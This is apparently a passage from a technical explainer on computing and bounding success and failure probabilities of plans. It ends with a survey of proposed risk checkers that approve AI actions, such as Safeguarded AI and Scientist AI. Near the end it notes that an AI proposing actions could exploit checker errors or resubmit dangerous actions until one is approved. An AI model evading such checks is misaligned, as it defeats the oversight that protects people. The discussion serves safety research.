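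The main limit for model checkers is the number of states. Interval iteration stores two numbers per state, which takes 16 gigabytes for a billion states, and the transitions need more. In a 2019 comparison summarised in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020), Storm and PRISM with default settings performed very similarly on the 43 problems that four general-purpose tools could all handle. Storm, also with default settings, was the fastest of all participants on about a third of the problems it supported. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes how Storm can also leave some probabilities as symbols and return an exact formula. For the machine that succeeds with probability q and breaks with probability r in each round, the formula would be q / (q + r).

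### Checks before attempting an exact figure

A reviewer with a plan and a model can go through the following questions, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. How many states can the plan reach? A program can list them without looking at the probabilities. Up to about a hundred million, backward recursion is realistic for a plan with a fixed number of steps. With loops, exact equations work for thousands of states, and interval iteration for many more.
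2. How many random events affect the outcome? Up to about 30, run every combination. If there are more but most are rare, run the likely combinations and accept an interval.
3. Which events share a cause? Draw a line between any two variables that appear in the same table, and let a program look for a good order of elimination. A table over 25 variables takes 268 megabytes, so this is still comfortable.
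4. Does a model counter finish? The number of variables won't tell, so it is best to give it an hour and see. If the probabilities are uncertain, use a compiler and keep the result.
5. How far is the answer from the threshold? If θ is 0.99 and the result is 0.97, eight correct digits are plenty. If the two agree in all the digits that the program guarantees, repeat the calculation with exact fractions.

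## What simulation and approximate counting can deliver

When a plan can reach too many states for an exact calculation and a model counter doesn't finish, a reviewer can still simulate the plan many times and see how often it succeeds. A single run is easy even in a succinct domain. A 100-step plan in a domain with 30 variables takes 3,000 weighted coin tosses per run, one for each variable at each step.

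The result is only an estimate. Its additive error is its distance from the true value, and its relative error is that distance as a percentage of the true value. For a success probability near 1/2, it hardly matters which one a reviewer uses. But if the failure probability is one in a million, an estimate of 0.01 is within an additive error of 0.01 even though it is ten thousand times the true value.

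### How many runs are enough

Suppose a plan succeeds with probability p, and a share s of N independent runs succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that s and p differ by ε or more is at most

2 × e^(−2Nε²)

For ε = 0.01, this falls below 5% at 18,445 runs. Other requirements lead to these numbers of runs:

| Additive error | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
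|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,521 | 2,902 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 38,005 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 | 7,254,329 |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or the length of the plan, which only affect how long each run takes.

The sand castle plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375, so at θ = 0.45 the correct answer is no. After 18,445 runs, the probability that the share of successes exceeds 0.45 is at most 0.3%.

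The guarantee applies to a plan chosen before the simulation. Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 plans 100 times each and proposes the one that succeeds most often. Even if every plan's true probability of success is 0.5, the proposed plan will have succeeded in about 66 of its 100 simulations. The reviewer should therefore simulate the proposed plan again with fresh random numbers.

### Why this does not contradict PP-completeness

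Simulation can answer the threshold question quickly unless the success probability is very close to θ, and in the hard instances from the PP-completeness proof it is extremely close. Suppose a formula has 30 variables, and either exactly half of all assignments satisfy it or one more than half do. The two success probabilities differ by 1/2^30. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 95% confidence in telling them apart only after about 8.5 × 10^18 runs, while trying every assignment takes only about a billion evaluations.

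With a guaranteed margin, the problem falls into BPP (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time), the class for which repeating a randomised program and taking the majority answer works well. If p always differs from θ by at least γ, the number of runs grows with 1/γ², which is polynomial as long as 1/γ is. (Strictly speaking, this is a "promise problem", because the program may answer anything when the guarantee doesn't hold.)

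Usually nobody can guarantee a margin between p and θ in advance. A reviewer can instead simulate first and answer "undecided" if θ lies within the error range of the estimate. Quadrupling the number of runs halves that range. Each additional check is another opportunity for error, so the reviewer should divide the permitted error probability among the checks, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on. If p equals θ exactly, this procedure will most likely never reach a decision.

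Finding a plan can be hard even with a large margin between each plan's probability of success and the threshold θ. In a deterministic domain, every plan succeeds with probability 0 or 1, so the margin at θ = 1/2 is as large as possible, but deciding whether a short plan exists is still NP-complete.

### Small risks

With Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a plan's failure probability to within one in a million takes about 1.8 trillion runs. Far fewer runs are enough to show that failures are this rare, provided none occur. If a plan fails with probability q, then N runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^N. For q = 1/1,000,000, this drops to 5% at about three million runs. So after three million runs without a failure, a reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million.

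A single failure among those runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. To get it back to one in a million, the reviewer would need about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further failure.

At a thousand runs per second, three million runs take 50 minutes. Showing that the risk is below one in a billion takes 35 days. These runs only show that the risk is below a limit, but estimating a risk of one in a million to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 million runs.

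### Steering simulations towards failure

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Suppose a plan fails only if three backup pumps all fail, each with probability 0.01, so the failure probability is one in a million. The simulation lets each pump fail with probability 1/2, so all three fail in about one run out of eight. The estimate weights each of these runs by the ratio of its true probability to its simulated one, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. One eighth of this is one in a million, the true failure probability. About 2,700 runs give the accuracy that took 384 million without importance sampling.

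The method depends on knowing how the plan can fail. Suppose a software fault with probability 1 in 100,000 also makes the plan fail, and the simulation leaves that probability unchanged. The true failure probability is then about 11 in a million, but 2,700 runs have only a 2.7% chance of including the fault. The reviewer will usually see an estimate of about one in a million with a small apparent error. The estimate is still right on average, because it is far too high in the rare cases when the runs include the fault.

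In theory, steering can be perfect. Let V(s) be the probability of failing from state s onwards. If the simulation multiplies the probability of moving from s to s′ by V(s′)/V(s), every run fails and has the same weight, which is the failure probability. But this requires knowing the values V(s), and the value at the initial state is already the probability that the simulation is meant to estimate.

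Another technique, splitting, suits failures that develop gradually. Suppose a robot's battery must fall through six warning levels before the plan fails, and reaches each level from the one before with probability 1/10. The simulation saves the states in which runs reach the first level, starts new runs from them, and repeats this at each level. The estimate is the product of the six observed shares of runs that reach the next level. If all runs that reach a level have the same chance of reaching the next, about 21,000 partial runs per level, or roughly 124,000 in total, give the 10% accuracy.

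Splitting needs a scale that measures how close a run is to failure. It doesn't help when failure comes in a single jump, or when the runs that seem closest to failure are not the ones that go on to fail. For example, a random assignment that satisfies 99 of a formula's 100 clauses may be far from any that satisfies all of them.

### Why no method works for every small risk

If "satisfied" in the evaluate domain stands for an accident instead of the goal, deciding whether an accident is possible is NP-complete. An estimate with any bound on its relative error is enough to settle this question, because it must be zero if the true probability is zero and positive otherwise. This is true even if the estimate may be wrong by a factor of a million.

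An efficient randomised method that estimated every failure probability within some factor would therefore solve every problem in NP and make NP equal to RP. RP is the class of problems for which a fast randomised program never outputs yes when the answer is no, and outputs yes at least half the time when the answer is yes. The program could use the estimates to fix the variables one at a time, keeping failure possible at each step, and then check the final assignment directly. Most theorists think NP and RP are different.

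Small probabilities can be hard to estimate even when it is obvious that they aren't zero. Suppose a plan succeeds if no two conflicting messages arrive, and every message arrives with probability 1/2. Success is always possible, since perhaps nothing arrives. Now let message a conflict with b, and b with c, and send ten copies of each message, with the same conflicts between copies. The largest group without a conflict is a and c. The number of successful outcomes is

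1 + 3 × 1,023 + 1,023² = 1,049,599

where 1,023 is the number of ways in which at least one of ten copies can arrive. If a and c conflicted as well, the last term would disappear and leave 3,070. Even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten therefore reveals the size of the largest conflict-free group. With enough copies this works for any list of conflicts, and finding that size is NP-hard in general.

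### Counting with a SAT solver

In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer showed that estimating the number of solutions is little harder than solving NP problems. As *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* (Pote, Meel and Yang, 2025) describes the result, a randomised program with an oracle for NP can estimate the number of solutions within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/ε. The program can estimate the number of failures as well as the number of successes.

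Exact counting seems to be much harder than approximate counting, since by Toda's theorem a polynomial-time algorithm with an oracle for exact counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. If P equals NP, estimating any success or failure probability to within 1% takes polynomial time, but computing it exactly might still be hard.

The method adds random constraints to the formula. Each constraint applies to a random set of variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) gives the intuition that each constraint keeps about half of the solutions. For example, (x or y) and (x or z) has five solutions. Requiring exactly one of x and y to be true leaves three, and doubling gives an estimate of 6. Requiring x and y to be equal leaves two, which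 gives an estimate of 4. The average of the two estimates is 5, the correct count.

If a formula has a million solutions, about 61 of them satisfy 14 such constraints. A satisfiability (SAT) solver can list these, and multiplying their number by 2^14 gives an estimate of the total. The right number of constraints isn't known beforehand, so the program searches for a number that leaves few enough solutions to list.

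For thirty years this method was only theoretical because SAT solvers were too weak. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) made it practical by introducing the program ApproxMC, which repeats the procedure with newly drawn constraints and returns the median, so a few bad estimates have little effect. In the basic version that Pote and colleagues describe, the program lists up to 72 solutions each time to get an estimate within a factor of 1.8. That limit rises to 1,299 for a factor of 1.1 and to more than 100,000 for a factor of 1.01. For 95% confidence, the program repeats the procedure 101 times.

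According to *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025), the second version of the program improved the search for the right number of constraints, the third and fourth handled formulas with these constraints more efficiently, and the fifth made the constraints shorter. The sixth rounds some of the results. Yang and Meel (2025) report in *Rounding meets approximate model counting* that rounding made the program four times as fast and let it solve 204 more test formulas.

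The seventh version, by Pote and colleagues, looks for the largest number of constraints that still leaves at least one solution, and no longer lists solutions. If this number is m, there are probably about 2^m solutions. Out of 2,247 test formulas, the seventh version solved 271 more than the sixth. In one example with about 13,000 variables, it calls the SAT solver 17 times, compared with 336 times for the sixth. Both counts are for an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 14 in either direction, and the seventh version cannot guarantee a factor of 2 or better. An estimate this rough can still be enough if the limit on a risk is one in a thousand and the estimate is one in a million.

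A SAT solver may take exponential time, so none of these programs is guaranteed to finish quickly. *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), a report on a research meeting, states that exact counters have improved so much that they often outperform approximate ones. Approximate counters remain useful for rough figures on very large formulas. They also do well at projected counting, which counts how many settings of some chosen variables can be extended to a full solution. An example is counting the combinations of faults for which a repair exists.

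A reviewer may not trust the program that produced an estimate. *Approximate Model Counting* (Tan and Yang, 2024) gives a computer-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and a verified program that checks the results of other implementations. The checker needs a trusted source of randomness, because a counter that could choose its own constraints might pick ones that remove most of the dangerous outcomes, and so report too low a risk.

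### When failure has a list of causes

Relative-error estimates are much easier to get if failure is a union of listed scenarios, each a combination of events. Engineers often have such a list from fault-tree analysis, which traces a system failure back to the component failures that can cause it. Each scenario on the list is a minimal cut set, a combination of component failures that is just sufficient to cause the system failure.

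Suppose a plan fails if at least two of three pumps fail, each with probability 0.1. The three failure scenarios are pairs of pumps failing (a and b, a and c, or b and c), each with probability 0.01. Their sum, 0.03, is an upper bound on the plan's failure probability. It is slightly too high because all three scenarios include the case where every pump fails, so the sum counts that case three times.

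Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to correct the sum in the 1980s. Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, describe it in this form:

1. Add up the probabilities of all scenarios.
2. Choose one scenario at random, in proportion to its probability. Let it happen, and draw all other events as usual.
3. Count how many scenarios happen in the resulting outcome, and call this number L.
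4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and multiply the sum from step 1 by the average of 1/L.

In the pump example, step 2 might choose pumps a and b. Pump c then works with probability 0.9, which makes L equal to 1, or fails too with probability 0.1, which makes L equal to 3. The average of 1/L is 0.9 + 0.1/3, or about 0.933, and multiplying by 0.03 gives 0.028, the exact failure probability. The correction works because an outcome in which L scenarios happen appears L times in the sum, and the factor 1/L makes it count once.

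Every simulated run is a failure, so it doesn't matter how rare failures are. With m scenarios, the average of 1/L is at least 1/m, which limits the number of runs needed. For 100 scenarios, about 111,000 runs are enough for a relative error of 10% with 95% confidence, whether the failure probability is 10^−6 or 10^−60.

The correction is small for three pumps, but it can be large when scenarios share a cause. Suppose the mains power fails with probability 0.001, and the plan then fails if any of 100 machines has a flat backup battery. Each battery is flat with probability 0.2, so each of the 100 scenarios has probability 0.0002, and their sum is 0.02. But every scenario requires the power to fail, so the true failure probability can't be above 0.001. With 100 batteries, at least one is almost certainly flat, so the true probability is almost exactly 0.001 and the simple sum is 20 times too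 high.

Engineers also compute an upper bound by treating the scenarios as independent and subtracting from 1 the product of the probabilities that each doesn't happen. This bound is valid if components fail independently and a further component failure can never repair the system. For a lower bound, they add up the scenarios' probabilities and subtract the probability of each pair of scenarios happening together.

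| | Two of three pumps | Power failure and flat battery |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Scenarios treated as independent | 0.0297 | 0.0198 |
| True failure probability | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Sum minus pairs | 0.027 | below zero |

The simple sum is an upper bound even if the scenarios are not independent, provided that their probabilities are right and the list is complete. So if the sum is already below the limit, the reviewer needs no simulation.

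Burkhardt and colleagues also made the method faster. Their program first draws a random whole number that is at least L, the number of scenarios that happen, with probability exactly 1/L. It then goes through the scenarios and stops as soon as more of them have happened than the number drawn, so it doesn't always have to count them all. The share of runs it completes estimates the average of 1/L. For 100,000 variables and as many scenarios, with a relative error of 5% and 95% confidence, the program took 12 seconds, while an implementation of the older method took five and a half hours. With 100 million of each, the new program took a little over six hours.

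The method also covers plans that succeed when every condition on a list holds, because such a plan fails when any condition fails. For (x or y) and (x or z) with fair coins, the failure scenarios are "x and y both false" and "x and z both false". Their probabilities sum to 1/2, the average of 1/L is 3/4, and the failure probability is therefore 3/8. A reviewer can estimate the failure probability of such a plan to within a given percentage of its true value in polynomial time, even if it is tiny. Doing the same for a tiny success probability is NP-hard, as Burkhardt and colleagues note. The tractable case is the more useful one, because a reviewer normally cares about small failure probabilities.

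*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the method works for any union of sets, not only for formulas, if a program can find the size of each set, draw random elements from it, and test whether a given element belongs to it. The list of sets must be short enough to go through, however, and in a long plan the combinations of events that lead to failure may be too numerous to list.

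### Deadlines and docks

Some of the #P-hard problems from earlier sections have efficient relative-error estimates. Kuldeep Meel's tutorial in the report by Marquis and colleagues includes knapsack counting among its standard examples. Knapsack counting covers the probability that a sequence of tasks meets a deadline when each task takes either its full time or no time, each with probability 1/2.

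A method Martin Dyer published in 2003 rounds the durations down to multiples of a coarse unit, then uses a small table to count the combinations that meet the deadline. Rounding lets in some combinations that are too long, but for n tasks the count is at most n + 1 times the true count, so the program can draw random combinations from the table and measure what share actually meet the deadline.

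The same method estimates the probability of missing the deadline. The four possible repairs take 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours, or 16 hours in total. The needed repairs therefore take more than 8 hours exactly when the unneeded ones take less than 8, and the method can estimate the probability of that. The probability is 7/16.

A reviewer can also efficiently estimate the success probability of the plan with robots and charging docks, even if that probability is extremely small. The November 2026 proofs that VP ≠ VNP rule out a polynomial-size arithmetic circuit for the probability, but if no message is certain to arrive, the probability equals the product of all the factors (1 − p) times the permanent of the table with entries p/(1 − p). In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a polynomial-time method that estimates the permanent of any table without negative entries to within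 a chosen percentage. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes further work on approximate counting, for example of perfect matchings.

### Networks

Many plans depend on a connection between two points, for messages or deliveries, in a network whose links fail at random. Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the probability of a connection is #P-complete, but for decades nobody knew whether one could estimate it efficiently. The Karp–Luby method doesn't settle this directly, because it would treat each route as a scenario, and there may be too many routes. A network with 30 stages and a choice of two links at each stage has about a billion.

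Another standard technique changes one link at a time and keeps the two points connected throughout, so that after many changes the network should be a random connected one. But it can get stuck. Suppose two separate routes of 20 links join the points, and every link works with probability 1/2. To get from a network in which only the first route works to one in which only the second does, the program has to pass through a network in which both work. Both routes work in only about one in two million of the connected networks.

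In 2023 two groups independently found efficient ways to estimate reliability in acyclic networks, in which no route returns to the same point. Feng and Guo (2023), in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs*, work backwards from the destination. (An FPRAS, or fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme, is a method that achieves any chosen relative error in polynomial time with high probability.) For each point, the program stores an estimate of the probability that the point can reach the destination, along with a set of random networks in which it can. A point can reach the destination if it can do so through at least one of its neighbours. This event is a union of one event per neighbour, so the program can apply the Karp–Luby method using the stored estimates and networks. It reuses the stored networks because drawing new ones each time would require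 exponentially many. Much of the proof shows that the estimates remain accurate despite this reuse.

In *Approximating Queries on Probabilistic Graphs*, Amarilli, van Bremen and colleagues (2023) instead translate the network into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads strings of symbols. They use an existing method to estimate how many strings the automaton accepts.

Neither of these methods is practical. For a network with 100 points and 300 links and a relative error of 1%, Feng and Guo's proven bound is about 6.6 × 10^31 steps, even without constant and logarithmic factors. They calculate that the automaton method is even slower.

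*Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) solved the problem for all networks, including those with cycles. By the same rough measure, its algorithm takes about 300 million steps for the example. The algorithm resembles splitting. It explores the network from the starting point and, on reaching each link, decides at random whether that link works. Whenever it reaches a new point, it can save what it has found so far and later restart from there, making new random choices for the links it had not yet reached. It handles the points roughly from the most to the least likely to be connected, so it reaches the improbable ones from the probable ones. It finds this order itself, and its accuracy is proven for every network.

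For a chain of 40 links that each work with probability 1/2, the probability of a connection is about one in a trillion. Plain simulation would produce about one success per trillion runs on average, but restarting the simulation 1,000 times at each link gives an estimate with a typical error of about 20%.

*An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids* (2026) reaches the same result through a more general counting problem, but Feng and colleagues point out that this method is much slower.

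These algorithms estimate the probability that the connection works, but a reviewer of a good network is more interested in the probability that it fails. If the connection works with probability 0.999999, an estimate of 0.995 has a relative error of 0.5%, but the corresponding failure probability, 0.005, is 5,000 times too high.

Estimating the failure probability directly seems to be harder. Feng and colleagues prove that an efficient relative-error method for it would also give one for #BIS, and this holds even if every link works with the same probability. #BIS is the problem of counting the sets of points that have no links among them, in a network whose points form two groups with links only between the groups. Theorists conjecture that this number cannot be estimated efficiently, though they have not shown that estimating it is NP-hard.

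If links work in both directions, a reviewer can at least get an upper bound on the probability that two particular points lose their connection. David Karger found an efficient relative-error method for estimating the probability that a network splits into two or more parts. The two points can lose their connection only if the network splits, so the probability of a split is at least as high. This bound is far too high, however, if a remote part of the network that the plan doesn't use is connected to the rest by a single unreliable link. Removing such parts first gives a better bound, which remains valid because a smaller network that still contains both points can't have more routes between them.

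## Risk limits proposed for plans made by AI systems

Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that an AI system should act only if a separate checker finds the risk of harm low enough. The checker's task is plan evaluation, with harm in place of the goal. Most of the proposals require an upper bound on the probability of harm, though the checker would often have to estimate that bound. None of them requires the exact probability.

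### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that each have three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof or a numerical guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model.

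The world model doesn't need a probability for everything. For human behaviour, it can list a person's possible actions without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to check every case.

The guarantee can take several forms, which the paper ranks from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing quantitative | none |
| 1–5 | tests, from ad hoc trials to automated searches for failures | no guaranteed figure |
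| 6–7 | a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | estimate with unknown error |
| 8 | the same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked | estimate with known error |
| 9 | a number that the true failure probability can't exceed | upper bound |
| 10 | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read | upper bound |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. Level 9 includes proofs that the probability of failure is zero. Plain simulation doesn't reach level 9, because its error limits hold only with a chosen confidence. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, it probably fails less than once per million miles. If failures are independent and equally likely in every mile, the confidence in that conclusion is only 63%.

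Researchers who propose such limits acknowledge that exact Bayesian inference, which would weigh all possible world models by the evidence, is usually intractable. They instead rely on trained neural networks and on sequential Monte Carlo, a sampling method that approaches the right answer as the number of samples grows. Formal proofs take a lot of work even for simple properties of software, and the researchers hope that AI systems will do much of it.

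Another proposal is to approve a system for a limited time and then check it again, on the grounds that a shorter horizon makes verification easier. The complexity results partly support this. A polynomial time limit makes looping plans easier to evaluate, but shortening a plan further may not help, because evaluating even a one-step plan can be PP-hard.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency) set out to build such a system. The original programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), gives an example of a limit: the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. An AI system would search for a proof that such a limit is met, and a simple, verified program would check the proof.

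The comparison with doing nothing adds little difficulty. For each possible sequence of chance events, a program can run the model once with the controller and once without it, and check whether anyone is harmed in the first run but not the second. If the runs are short, comparing the total probability of the sequences where this happens with the limit is still a problem in PP.

The thesis also requires the bound to hold under every plausible starting condition, which adds much more complexity. Thirty true-or-false variables can describe about a billion starting conditions. Looking for one that breaks the limit is like E-MAJSAT, with the starting condition in place of the planner's choices. Checking that none does is therefore co-NP^PP-complete in general, like evaluating a partially ordered plan by its worst order.

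Simulation is also much less useful here. Suppose harm is certain under one of a billion starting conditions and impossible under the others. Simulations from random starting conditions will probably miss that one, and finding it can be as hard as solving the satisfiability problem.

A proof can sometimes avoid the search altogether. One type of certificate that Dalrymple lists uses a supermartingale, a quantity whose average never rises from one step to the next. Suppose a hospital has six units of a drug in reserve. Each day the reserve grows by one unit with probability 10/11 and shrinks by one with probability 1/11, and patients come to harm if it reaches zero. Give a reserve of r units the value 1/10^r. Each day this value either falls to a tenth or rises tenfold, and on average it is multiplied by

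10/11 × 1/10 + 1/11 × 10 = 1

So the average stays at its starting value of one in a million. Because an empty reserve has the value 1, the probability of running out can't exceed one in a million, whether the plan lasts 100 days or forever.

Some plans within their risk limit probably have no certificate of safety that is both short and easy to check. If all such plans had one, PP would be contained in NP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP.

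Dalrymple doubts that a checker for complex world models can be both fast enough to approve actions in real time and usable during training. A backup controller can make slow checks safe. Before each action, the verifier has to confirm that the backup could still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, so a check that takes too long reduces performance but not safety.

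The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that many of the capabilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway. Nora Ammann's May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* adds that timely international agreement on such checkers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof.

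The new thesis still includes upper bounds on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Ammann writes that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable, and hopes to train neural networks as certificates that take much less computation to check than to find. But the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA has cancelled a planned second phase on physical systems.

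### The worst plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. The checker starts with a prior probability for each theory, updates it on the data, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives too high a probability of harm.

To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. Here is an example with four theories:

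| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 0.089, so the action would pass a limit of 0.1. With α = 0.1, theories A and B count as plausible, and the bound is 0.3. With α = 0.01, all four theories count, and the bound rises to 0.9. The cautious checker blocks the action in both cases.

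The theorem states that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm stays below the bound at all times. The true theory has to be on the list, and choosing α requires some idea of its prior probability. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α that small, every theory counts before any data arrive, so the checker has to use the highest probability of harm that any of the 1,024 gives.

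A second theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source. It guarantees that a similar bound will hold once there is enough data, but it does not give the amount required.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated machine with ten possible actions. The machine explodes if the reward for an action is too high, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 episodes, the checker blocked almost every action when α was small, and the machine often exploded when α was close to 1. Values in between did about as well as the weighted average.

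Even in this small test, a plan can stay within a risk limit for each action and still have a high overall risk. If every action carries a 10% risk of explosion, the risk over 25 actions is about 93%.

The bound is an upper bound in theory, but the checker would have to estimate it. The paper lists two open problems: how to calculate the theories' probabilities efficiently and how to find a cautious theory. It suggests training a neural network in advance to give quick approximate answers, and notes that finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating their probabilities. This fits the complexity results, since searching for a theory that predicts too much harm again resembles E-MAJSAT if variables describe the theories.

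### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without pursuing goals. The system would block an action if the probability of breaking a safety rule were too high under any plausible interpretation of the rule.

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing the design and reports a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is, given the evidence. The network can answer directly or average over several sampled explanations, and its accuracy depends on the available computing power.

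The safety check withholds an answer if giving it would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answer. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increases the odds about tenfold, as does raising it from 10% to 53%. Estimates of the odds therefore need a small relative error even when harm is very unlikely, and no efficient method can achieve that for every model unless NP equals RP.

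The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would cause too much harm despite the check. The argument is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. The bound doesn't limit the risk of a particular plan, and it doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

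| Proposal | Figure | Type | Computed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | probability of breaking the specification | upper bound, or an estimate that converges on one | proof or sampling |
| Dalrymple, 2024 | harm compared with doing nothing, for every starting condition | upper bound | AI proof search and a verified checker |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | highest risk under any plausible theory | upper bound with confidence 1 − δ | neural estimate |
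| *Superintelligent Agents*, 2025 | highest risk under any plausible interpretation | upper bound | neural estimate |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | increase in the log-odds of harm | estimate | neural network, with or without sampled explanations |

### A limit of one in a million

Suppose a checker has to decide whether the probability of harm within 100 steps of a succinct model is below one in a million.

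Checking a plan against such a low limit is still PP-hard, even if the plan has only one step. In the evaluate domain, suppose harm occurs if the random assignment satisfies the formula and 19 further coin tosses all come up heads. The probability of harm is then above 1/2^20, or about one in a million, exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula.

An exact answer is realistic if the plan can reach few states, involves few random events or has low treewidth. A model counter sometimes finishes on other plans too. Otherwise, an upper bound on the probability of harm may be enough. The checker can add up the probabilities of all listed causes of harm, or find a certificate like the one for the drug reserve. It can also limit the risk of each step to less than one in 100 million, whatever happened in earlier steps, which keeps the total risk over 100 steps below one in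 a million.

If a statistical answer is acceptable, about three million simulated runs without harm give 95% confidence that a plan's risk is below one in a million. Ten million runs can distinguish a risk of at most one in two million from a risk of at least one in 500,000. The first would produce at most five harmful runs on average, and the second at least 20. A checker that rejects plans with 12 or more harmful runs will be wrong less than 3% of the time in either case.

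No known method works in general if the risk may be extremely close to the limit, as it can be in the evaluate domain. A limit that must hold for every starting condition or every plausible theory can be infeasible to check even with a wide margin, because the checker may have to find a single bad case among billions.

The checker can still be safe if it rejects every plan it can't decide on. But unless PP equals P, a polynomial-time checker that never approves a plan above the limit must also reject some plans below it. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed excessive caution as an open problem and suggested that a mentor could show the system which behaviour is harmless.

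### Objections and replies

According to Dalrymple, many people think quantitative guarantees for AI are either impossible or impractical, because the work would take too long and add too little value over using AI models directly. The programme was meant to demonstrate otherwise, starting with problems that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts, such as balancing a power grid.

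Others object that the world may be too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably only if sufficiently accurate models were possible. They would count the chance that the model is wrong as part of the risk, so under a limit of one in a million over 100 steps, the probability of error could be at most about one in 100 million per step.

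The safety rule itself can be incomplete. *Superintelligent Agents* says that a foolproof rule might have to list exponentially many forbidden behaviours, and proposes checking all plausible interpretations instead. Aviation keeps the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, and the paper says AI is still far from such precise figures.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the AI system proposing the actions might also learn to exploit errors in the risk estimates. Even without learning, a system can get a dangerous action approved through repeated attempts. If the checker wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a system that proposes 1,000 dangerous actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

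LawZero's 2026 argument addresses hidden goals in the predictor but not ordinary errors of this kind. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.
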